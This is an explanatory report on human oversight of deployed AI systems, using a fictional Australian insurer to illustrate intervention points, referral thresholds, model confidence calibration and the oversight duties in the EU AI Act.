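# Human Oversight of Deployed AI Systems: Points of Intervention, Escalation Paths and Australia's Accountability Principle

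## What human oversight of an AI system is

In human oversight of an AI system, people watch the system while it is in use and have the knowledge, authority and means to change what it does or stop it. A radiologist who corrects a report drafted by an AI tool and an engineer who withdraws the tool after its error rate climbs are both overseeing it. In the interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), overseers monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues also require an organisation to deliberately assign people to the role and train them for it. They would judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

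### The system and the organisations around it

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre, the Australian Government body that advises industry on adopting AI, defines an AI system in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI model is the part that does the inferring. The system also includes databases, filters, screens and links to other software. An organisation deploys the system by using it on real cases.

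The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the system around it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to provide a product or service, or to run its own work. A bank that buys a risk-assessment system and uses it to decide on home loans is a deployer. One organisation can be both, and the distinction is less clear when a deployer heavily customises what it bought. The European Union's AI Act calls a developer that puts a system on the market a "provider". The distinction matters for oversight because the deployer's staff see the customers and the individual cases, while often only the developer can retrain the model.

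A fictional Australian insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. It uses an AI system, bought from an outside developer, that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The insurer's staff can override the system, which means replacing or disregarding its output. The insurer is the deployer, and the people whose claims it refuses have probably never heard of the developer.

The company is invented, but the setting is plausible. Libatique (2026) reported in *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest* that the Australian insurer IAG will work with OpenAI on AI voice agents for claims after natural disasters. Extreme weather alone led to 264,000 insurance claims in Australia in 2025.

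### Why AI systems need more of it than ordinary software

Developers of ordinary software write the rules the program follows, so if it refuses a claim, a programmer can trace the refusal to a line of code. According to the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, AI developers mostly work by setting an objective and some constraints, choosing a body of data, and running a learning algorithm that produces the model. Nobody writes the rules the model applies, and often nobody can identify them afterwards. Testing before launch finds some of the failures, and others appear once the system is in use.

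The behaviour can also change after launch. A system may start giving different answers because it has learned from additional data or because the developer has replaced the underlying model. Performance can also decline while the model stays the same, because new cases no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Engineers call this model drift. If the fictional insurer rewrites its flood cover, for example, a model trained on decisions under the old wording becomes a poor guide to decisions under the new wording.

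Scale also matters, because an AI system can repeat the same mistake across many cases. The Centre gives the example of a biased hiring system, which could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices. Suppose the fictional insurer's system has learned to treat a certain kind of storm damage to roofs as ordinary wear, which the policy excludes, and this damage appears in 3% of claims. A human assessor who made the same mistake and handled 200 claims a month would wrongly refuse about six of them, while the system would recommend 300 wrong refusals a month.

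Ordinary software also repeats its mistakes, and a badly coded exclusion would affect the same 300 claimants. But a programmer could find it, correct it and reasonably expect the rest of the program to behave as before. With a learned model, the deployer's staff mostly find out what it does by checking its outputs, so they have to keep monitoring it for as long as it runs. How much monitoring is justified depends on the harm the system could do. A system that suggests when to reorder stock can cause a late delivery, while one that screens job or loan applications can shut people out of work or credit, possibly in breach of discrimination law.

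### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot act on a case until a person approves. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that handles claims of up to A$500 from Australian households whose food spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents, each a piece of software with its own task, share the routine work. They check that the policy covers the loss, that there was a storm, and that nothing suggests fraud, and they calculate an amount. The last agent writes a summary for a member of staff, who must make the payment decision before any money is paid. The process takes less than five minutes from the filing of the claim to the final human review.

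A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots navigate and pick items on their own. A safety operator monitors the fleet on a dashboard with camera feeds and intervenes when something looks wrong, but the robots would keep working if the operator left.

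Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a "gate" and the person on the loop a "switch". Their causal test is whether the process would still produce an output if the person did nothing. A system that waits for approval has a gate, while one that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a limited time has a switch. The two arrangements look almost identical on a screen, but when staff fall behind, a gate produces a backlog and a switch produces decisions that nobody has looked at.

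People often use the phrase "human in the loop" more loosely than this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to several traditions: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback helps to train the model. Companies also use it loosely. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes the insurer's AI as subject to human-in-the-loop oversight, and explains this as designated people monitoring its use and being able to intervene. By Baum and Laux's test, those people are on the loop rather than in it. Some of them must be, because Allianz also reports that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. A deployer that sees the phrase in a supplier's brochure should ask what happens to a case when nobody approves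 it.

Even if staff have the power to override the AI system, the fictional insurer must still decide which recommendations need approval before they take effect. It could hold every recommendation until a claims officer approves it, let payments go out automatically and hold only the refusals, or let everything through and rely on officers to catch mistakes in time.

An approval step does not guarantee oversight either. Baum and Laux define oversight as an on-the-loop role only, so someone who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and clicking does not make them its overseer. They accept that one person can hold both roles, though with some tension between them. Other definitions are less strict. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it counts as oversight any active involvement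 of a person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The stricter definition seems hard to apply in an ordinary claims office, where the officer who approves a case is often the only person who looks at it. Under either definition, an officer who approves every case without reading it is not providing oversight, and legal tests of meaningful oversight depend on much the same point.

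### One case and the whole system

If the fictional insurer spreads its claims across 30 officers, each officer sees about 333 files a month, including about ten of the 300 wrong roof refusals. A careful officer overrides all ten but may well think they are just odd cases, because nobody sees all 300.

An analyst who compares refusal rates by type of damage would see the pattern quickly. The analyst could also press for remedies that no single officer could arrange, such as retraining the model or no longer using it for roof claims. But the comparison would not help a claimant whose refusal letter has already been sent.

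Gaube and colleagues call these two jobs real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses combined data over days or weeks to prevent future harm, for example by noticing that a model's performance is drifting and having it retrained. It can also reveal problems that no individual decision shows, such as unfair treatment of one group. Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight, in which a person enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital compliance officer, for instance, might use patients' reports to require retraining.

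In practice, insurers combine the levels. For its small Australian claims, Allianz sends possible rejections to experienced claims handlers and gives managers dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes.

People can also control how a system handles a case before the case arrives. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it, as Baum and Laux point out, but a person can adjust the distance at which braking starts and revise that setting with experience. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, predicts that such tasks will become more common as systems act with more autonomy.

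### Oversight, escalation and accountability

Oversight means being able to see a problem and intervene, as an officer at the fictional insurer does when she spots a wrong refusal and overrides it. If she then reports the run of roof refusals to the head of claims because she has no power to change the system herself, she is escalating the problem, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise. Accountability concerns who answers for the refusals afterwards.

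The public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, a regulator or a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* likewise defines accountability as answerability, which requires that the actor recognises the forum's authority, that the forum can interrogate the actor, and that the actor's power has limits. In this sense, a manager whom nobody can question is not accountable, even if the organisation has formally made them responsible.

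The fictional insurer could have any one of these without the other two:

- **Oversight alone.** Officers can override any recommendation, but they have nobody to report a pattern to and no manager answers for the refusals. The same mistake comes back every month, and officers correct it one file at a time when they notice it.
- **Escalation alone.** Call-centre staff can send a complaint to the head of claims within the hour. The head of claims outranks them but cannot see why the system recommended a refusal or change its output, and nobody has to answer for the result.
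- **Accountability alone.** A named executive answers to the board for every claims decision and can lose a bonus over it. Nobody watches the system, though, and no complaint travels that far up, so the executive learns about the roofs from a journalist.

Having people near a system can make gaps like these harder to see. The EDPS warns that an organisation should not add a human to a decision process to deflect accountability for what the system does. It also recounts how Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise school grades, leaving about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group did not provide oversight because it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

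A leader can hand the daily work of oversight to staff or contractors. But under the Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails*, leaders cannot delegate or outsource accountability for the safe use of AI. The 2025 guidance has since updated this voluntary standard.

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) contains eight voluntary principles. Under the eighth, a single sentence on accountability, those responsible for the different phases of an AI system's life should be "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes of the AI systems", and organisations should make human oversight possible. The fictional insurer would therefore need a person who answers for its claims decisions, as well as officers who can see and override the system's recommendations. The principle does not mention escalation, so the insurer would have to work out for itself how officers should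 report 300 bad refusals to that person.

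## Choosing where humans intervene

A person can check an AI system before it handles any cases, while it is handling one, or after it has finished. The fictional insurer must choose among these because it lacks the resources to check carefully at all three points. Engineers faced the same choice in aircraft and control rooms decades before anyone used machine learning to assess claims.

### Types and levels of automation

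In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the first level the computer gives no help. At the fifth it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At the tenth it acts alone and ignores the person. Baum and Laux's gate and switch correspond roughly to levels five and six.

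Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four types of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the fictional insurer's system could sort documents and estimate repair costs on its own, while an officer still makes every refusal. They wanted designers to consider first how a given mix of levels would affect people's workload, skills and grasp of the situation, and only then reliability and the consequences of errors, because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to assess claims and now approves recommendations has a different job, and may gradually get worse at assessing claims.

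Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people took the levels. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) rejected the idea, suggested by a single scale, that more automation must mean less human control. Their seven myths, as the University of Colorado Boulder lists them, include the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension and that its levels are clearly separated. They distinguished self-sufficiency, roughly the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, roughly the freedom to decide what to do. For example, a claims system may be able to assess a roof without help but have no permission to refuse the claim.

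Another criticism is that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, on this point in a reply, and wanted research to move out of artificial laboratory settings. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how well officers will perform, but asking about each step of the work separately is still useful.

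### Six points of intervention

**Setting limits before use.** At this point a person sees test results and a risk assessment, but no real cases. They can forbid some uses, cap the amounts the system may pay, or refuse to release it. Under the Australian Government's guardrails, organisations should document uses that carry an unacceptable risk, and the person accountable for the system must authorise its deployment after a review confirms that it meets every acceptance criterion. The fictional insurer might decide that the system may never refuse a claim involving an injury. Setting limits takes some staff time at the start, and the organisation forgoes the savings from every case they exclude. Limits miss problems that the tests did not cover, so if the test data included few storm claims, the mistake about roofs would go undetected.

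An officer who approves cases before the system acts sees the claim file and the recommendation, and can change the outcome before it affects the claimant. If a review takes 15 minutes and costs $15, reviewing all 10,000 claims costs the fictional insurer $150,000 a month, and every claimant waits. The cost rises when an AI agent needs approval for several steps in one case. If the insurer requires review only for refusals, and the system refuses a fifth of claims, the cost falls to $30,000 a month, but nobody checks the payments. Officers reviewing cases one at a time also miss patterns that appear only across many files.

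**Handling referred cases.** The officer sees only the claims that the system marks as doubtful or that a fixed rule selects, such as any claim above $10,000. With fewer files, the officer can spend longer on each and decide it from scratch. Referring 8% of claims would cost $12,000 a month at the same $15 each.

Referrals are more useful when they include the reason for the doubt. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a referral method for content moderation, in which companies decide whether posts and videos break their rules. The method separates cases that lack evidence, such as an ambiguous image, from cases that the rules do not clearly cover. Senior reviewers take the cases that lack evidence, while the company responds to gaps in the rules by rewriting them or retraining the model. In a claims office, a claim with a blurred photograph would similarly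 go to an experienced officer, and a claim involving an unclear flood clause would go to the people who write the policies.

Referral misses cases where the system is confident and wrong. The fictional insurer's system would probably refuse the 300 roof claims without marking any as doubtful.

**Checking a sample afterwards** lets a reviewer see finished cases, sometimes with evidence that arrived later, such as a roofer's report. The reviewer can reopen a decision and report a pattern. Reviewing 200 random claims a month would cost the fictional insurer $3,000, and about six of those claims would involve the roof damage. These six would reach a reviewer despite the system's high confidence. The other 294 claimants would get nothing unless somebody recognised the pattern and searched for their claims, and by then all 300 would already have received refusal letters.

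**A human can review a decision when the affected person asks.** The reviewer sees the person's objection and often new evidence, and can reverse the decision and compensate the person for the delay. Under the Australian Government's guardrails, organisations should set up a process for receiving and answering challenges, and name someone to oversee it. They should also disclose when AI plays a part in a decision, since people can hardly challenge its role if they don't know about it. This kind of review takes more work than a routine check because the reviewer has to assess the case again from the start. If the reviewer just runs it through the same system, the system will most likely recommend the same decision.

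Review on request misses everyone who does not ask. If one in ten of the 300 wrongly refused roof claimants objects, the fictional insurer hears from 30 people, and the other 270 accept a wrong refusal. Those who do not object may include people with poor English or little spare time, or people who assume that the insurer knows its own policy. Mistaken payments are even less likely to be found this way, because few people complain about receiving too much.

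**Changing or withdrawing the whole system.** A manager sees totals and trends, including refusal rates, overrides, complaints and sampling results. The manager can lower a payment cap, stop the system from handling roof claims, withdraw it or have the developer retrain it. This prevents more future errors than any other intervention, but it can also add the most work. At 15 minutes a claim, withdrawal would give the fictional insurer's staff 2,500 extra hours of work a month. Trends take time to appear, and acting on them does not help past claimants. The manager may also depend on the developer, which is why the guardrails call for deployers and suppliers to agree in advance who monitors the system and who intervenes.

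### Severity, reversibility, time and volume

Four features of the decision determine which of these points a deployer needs. The first is severity. If one mistake can ruin someone, a person should normally review the decision before the system acts, because checking a sample of decisions afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. The Australian Government says more cautiously in its guardrails that high-impact decisions "may warrant direct human oversight".

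Whether an error can be reversed can matter as much as its size. If the fictional insurer underpays a claim by $400, it can send the rest the following week, but if it refuses emergency repairs and the ceiling falls in, a later payment does not undo the damage. Checking decisions afterwards suits errors that the insurer can still correct when it finds them.

The time available limits what a person can do. For split-second actions such as emergency braking, people can only set limits in advance. Claims usually allow hours or days for review, but waiting can also do harm. A family that needs a hotel room tonight is better off if the system automatically pays up to a fixed cap and a person checks the payment tomorrow.

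The volume of outputs limits how many people can review. According to Bachar and colleagues, moderation systems must decide billions of times a day whether to trust a model or send its output to a reviewer. People cannot review everything at that scale. The fictional insurer could have staff review every claim in a quiet month, but a large storm might triple the number of claims in a week. It would also bring the unusual damage on which the model is least reliable, so the insurer should plan its checks for storm weeks rather than for the average month.

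These considerations can conflict. When errors are severe and irreversible but cases arrive too fast for anyone to read, the deployer has to narrow what the system may do, or not use it for that task. Most of the fictional insurer's claims are less extreme. It could pay small claims automatically and review a sample of them, hold refusals of urgent repairs until a person approves them, and let the system refer doubtful cases among the rest to staff. The insurer then has to decide how much doubt justifies a referral.

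### A simple rule for referral

A review is worthwhile when it reduces expected loss by more than the reviewer's time costs. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case and L the loss if a wrong decision stands. Without review, the expected loss is p × L.

Now suppose a review costs c and the reviewer catches a share s of the errors. The organisation pays c and still loses p × (1 − s) × L, on average, from errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper option when

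c + p × (1 − s) × L < p × L.

Subtracting p × (1 − s) × L from both sides leaves the rule: refer the case when

p × s × L > c.

Dividing by s × L gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a review, c ÷ (s × L). In the fictional insurer's case, let c be $15 and s be 0.6. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, the threshold is 15 ÷ 600, so officers should see every claim with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If a wrong decision costs $50, the threshold is 15 ÷ 30, so a review is worth its cost only when the chance of error is above 50%. If a wrong decision costs less than $25, a review would cost more than it saves even if the system were certainly wrong.

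The answer depends heavily on whose losses L includes. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a moderation error from the business a company would lose as customers left. An insurer using this method would assign a low cost to wrongly refusing a claim whenever the claimant was unlikely to switch insurers. For decisions about people's homes, L should include the claimant's losses from the mistake.

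The rule also leaves out the losses reviewers cause when they overturn correct recommendations. And it treats s as fixed, although people tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) criticise earlier referral methods for assuming this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, and their own method accounts for how much work the expert has already done. If the fictional insurer's officers catch only 30% of errors late in a shift, the threshold for a $1,000 mistake rises from 2.5% to 5%. Sending tired officers more files may lower s further.

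Finally, the rule needs a value for p. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a perfect reviewer (s = 1) and proves that expected cost rises as a system's estimate of its own accuracy moves further from the truth in either direction. A system acts on cases it should refer if it is overconfident, and gives people unnecessary work if it is underconfident.

### Systems that learn when to defer

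Developers can train a model to learn which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert, instead of writing a threshold by hand. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces this approach, called learning to defer, to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), training such a system takes a lot of labelled data, including the experts' own answers, and ties the system closely to those experts. The fictional insurer might have to collect new answers whenever many of its officers changed.

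*No Need for Learning to Defer?* offers an alternative without such training, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. The deployer chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, say 95% of the time. An insurer could then refer a claim to a human whenever the set contained both "pay" and "refuse".

Assigning each case to either the system or a person can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which the machine gets one clue and the expert gets another. Neither clue is enough alone, so even a perfect choice between the machine and the expert leaves errors that combining the clues could avoid. Something similar could happen with a roof claim if the system has compared thousands of photographs and the officer has learned by phone that the roof was new.

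A different design leaves every decision with the person and has the system select which information to show. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes an experiment by Noti and Chen (2023), in which people predicted the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. A program revealed an algorithm's risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People made more accurate predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

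Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several arrangements. They first had 1,501 people in the United States judge whether statements were true, with a probability estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each one. They used the results to decide which statements to automate, then tested the arrangements on new participants. In the arrangements with automation, people judged only the statements on which the AI was unsure, roughly those with an estimate between one third and two thirds.

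| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

Referring only some statements to people did better than having people check them all, because participants often departed from the AI's estimate when the AI was confident and usually right. But the gain over full automation was small, and it shrinks as models improve. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. The best share of statements to refer fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit over full automation fell from 2.3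 percentage points to 0.4.

The participants were members of the public, and the experiment counted every mistake equally. A claims office has trained staff, and some of its mistakes are much more serious than others, so the rule above could still justify referring an expensive claim even when the AI is fairly confident about it. But the results are a good reason to doubt that having a person approve every case is automatically safest.

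Language models can also decide which cases to refer to a human, but they differ widely in when they do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a simple prediction was for similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model referred half its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. A deployer that swapped one for the other could greatly change its officers' workload, even if it kept every setting the same.

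Instructions helped in some cases. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a referral, and allowed it more reasoning, the share of correct referral decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a smaller model to calculate the expected penalties produced almost perfect decisions, as long as the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

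Good average performance can hide problems. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists risks of deferral, including error rates that differ between groups and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision. For instance, if the fictional insurer's system were overconfident about claims written in poor English, it would refer too few of them, and those claimants would get too little human attention.

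### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it states 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When predicting a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right, but the real chance was 9.6%.

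A nine-point gap would badly distort the fictional insurer's referrals. When a mistake would cost $1,000, the system should refer any claim with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If it overstates its accuracy by nine points, it refers only claims whose real chance of error is above 11.5%. A claim with a 10% chance of error would go unreviewed, although a $15 review would prevent an expected loss of $60.

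Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one 0.01. Someone who guessed among the four options and stated 25% confidence would average 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored about 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, scored 0.367, so a deployer cannot assume that a newer model will be better calibrated.

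A strong model can still misjudge its ability to do difficult work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average but solved 10.3%. Its estimates still carried some information, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

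Scores like these can help rank cases even when the probabilities are wrong. If the fictional insurer has time for 800 reviews, it can refer the 800 claims with the lowest confidence. But it cannot determine from the ranking whether 800 is too few, because the referral rule requires actual probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can be corrected using information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry well-calibrated information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. Calibration improved four- to sevenfold with a method that reads this information and adjusts the stated confidence to match it. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that buys a finished system usually lacks.

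A deployer can instead compare confidence scores with results. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. The fictional insurer could do the same with fewer bands. If officers found that 6% of recommendations in the 97–99% band were wrong, and a mistake costs $1,000, the insurer would refer that whole band. To measure the error rate, the insurer must also review a random sample of claims the system did not refer. It must repeat the exercise whenever the developer changes the model.

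## What a person needs for oversight to be meaningful

Once the fictional insurer has decided which claims go to an officer, the officer needs the means to judge them. If she lacks those means and approves a wrong refusal of a roof claim, her sign-off does nothing for the claimant. Philosophers, psychologists and lawmakers have all tried to define what makes oversight more than a sign-off, and their answers overlap a good deal.

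### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer can do this if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). The fictional insurer could fail to meet any of these conditions.

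Suppose an insurer's claims screen has an "approve" button but no override button. The claims officer sees that the policy covers a damaged roof, but she lacks the causal power to stop the system's refusal from going out. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A comment box that nobody reads would be another. How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

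Suppose the officer has an override button but sees only the recommendation, not the claim file. She lacks epistemic access, so any override would be a guess. She needs to know enough to recognise a probable mistake and which action would prevent it. That includes knowing what information the system received, because if nobody uploaded the roofer's report, the recommendation may be sensible given the input and still be wrong.

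A target of 200 claims a day weakens self-control. It leaves 2.4 minutes for each claim in an eight-hour day, compared with the 15 minutes assumed earlier for a proper review. By mid-afternoon the officer may be clicking through files she had intended to read. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to self-control, and time pressure as a threat to causal power and epistemic access, so the target threatens all three. Too little work can also be a problem. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is.

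Finally, the insurer could pay a bonus for agreeing with the system. Even an officer with the button, the file and plenty of time would then have a reason to let a wrong refusal stand. Such conflicts can arise without a bonus. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates to interview. When the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the two duties conflict. A claims officer judged on the total cost of claims faces a similar conflict.

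On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so the insurer cannot fairly blame an officer for a refusal she had no means to change. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ.

They reached the four conditions by argument rather than experiment, and deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) tries to make the conditions more practical using principles from work design research. Designers may not be able to keep out an overseer with bad intentions, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work more motivating. Even a well-equipped overseer may achieve little. Gaube and colleagues point out that results also depend on how easy the errors are to detect and how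 well the available interventions work.

### Meaningful human control

A different account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by arguing that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop might only push a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, with too little information and too few options to control anything.

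"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that it always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must also understand what the system can actually do.

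The fictional insurer's system fails the tracking condition on roof claims. It refuses a claim even when a storm tore off the tiles, a fact that should change the decision. The insurer could look for such failures by changing one fact in a set of test claims, such as the date of the storm, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

Tracing can fail even when the insurer can name the many people involved, because none of them understood enough to be in control. The developer's engineers may understand only the model, the officers only the policy, and the executive who approved the purchase neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible who lacked the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

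The two accounts can disagree about the same system. Sterz and colleagues examine the person doing the overseeing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven examine the system together with everyone who designed and runs it, and they think a system can be highly autonomous and still under human control. It might therefore qualify even if nobody approves each action. Some other writers on weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The law on AI decisions is similarly divided. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how organisations design and run a system, while under data protection law what matters is whether a person was really involved in each decision.

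### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems and mainly binds the provider, that is, the developer. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. Some of these measures belong in the system itself, and the provider can leave others for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

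- **(a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.** A claims officer would need to know, for example, that the developer tested the system on very few storm claims.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** If the screen shows "0.9", the officer must know whether that is the chance that the policy covers the claim, the chance that the recommendation is right, or something else.
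- **(d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.**
- **(e) Intervene in its operation or stop it**, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. In a claims office, a safe state might mean that claims wait for staff and no further refusals go out.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

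Sterz and colleagues matched the five items to their own conditions. Items (d) and (e) concern causal power and self-control, (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, and (b) concerns both epistemic access and self-control. Their remaining condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent in the list because the Act mostly regulates conduct rather than motives. For example, paying overseers a bonus for agreeing with the system would not clearly breach any of the five items. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list as uneven, because a stop button is a concrete requirement while "understand the limitations" could mean almost anything. They add that the list names automation bias but omits exhaustion, and covers the system's output but not its input.

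Article 26, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources. Even if a developer supplied a well-designed override button under Article 14, the deployer could still breach Article 26 by assigning oversight to a temporary worker who isn't authorised to use it.

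Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and, when a risk appears, suspend it and inform others, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. When a system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them too, according to the compliance company Blue Note Logic.

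Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

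The rules do not apply to a system already in use before the relevant start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same regulation weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

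The fictional insurer is Australian, so the Act would apply to it only if it did business in the EU. Even then, the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a system for home claims would probably not be high-risk. The insurer could still use the two articles as a checklist when it buys a system and assigns staff to it.

### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU and the UK

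Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

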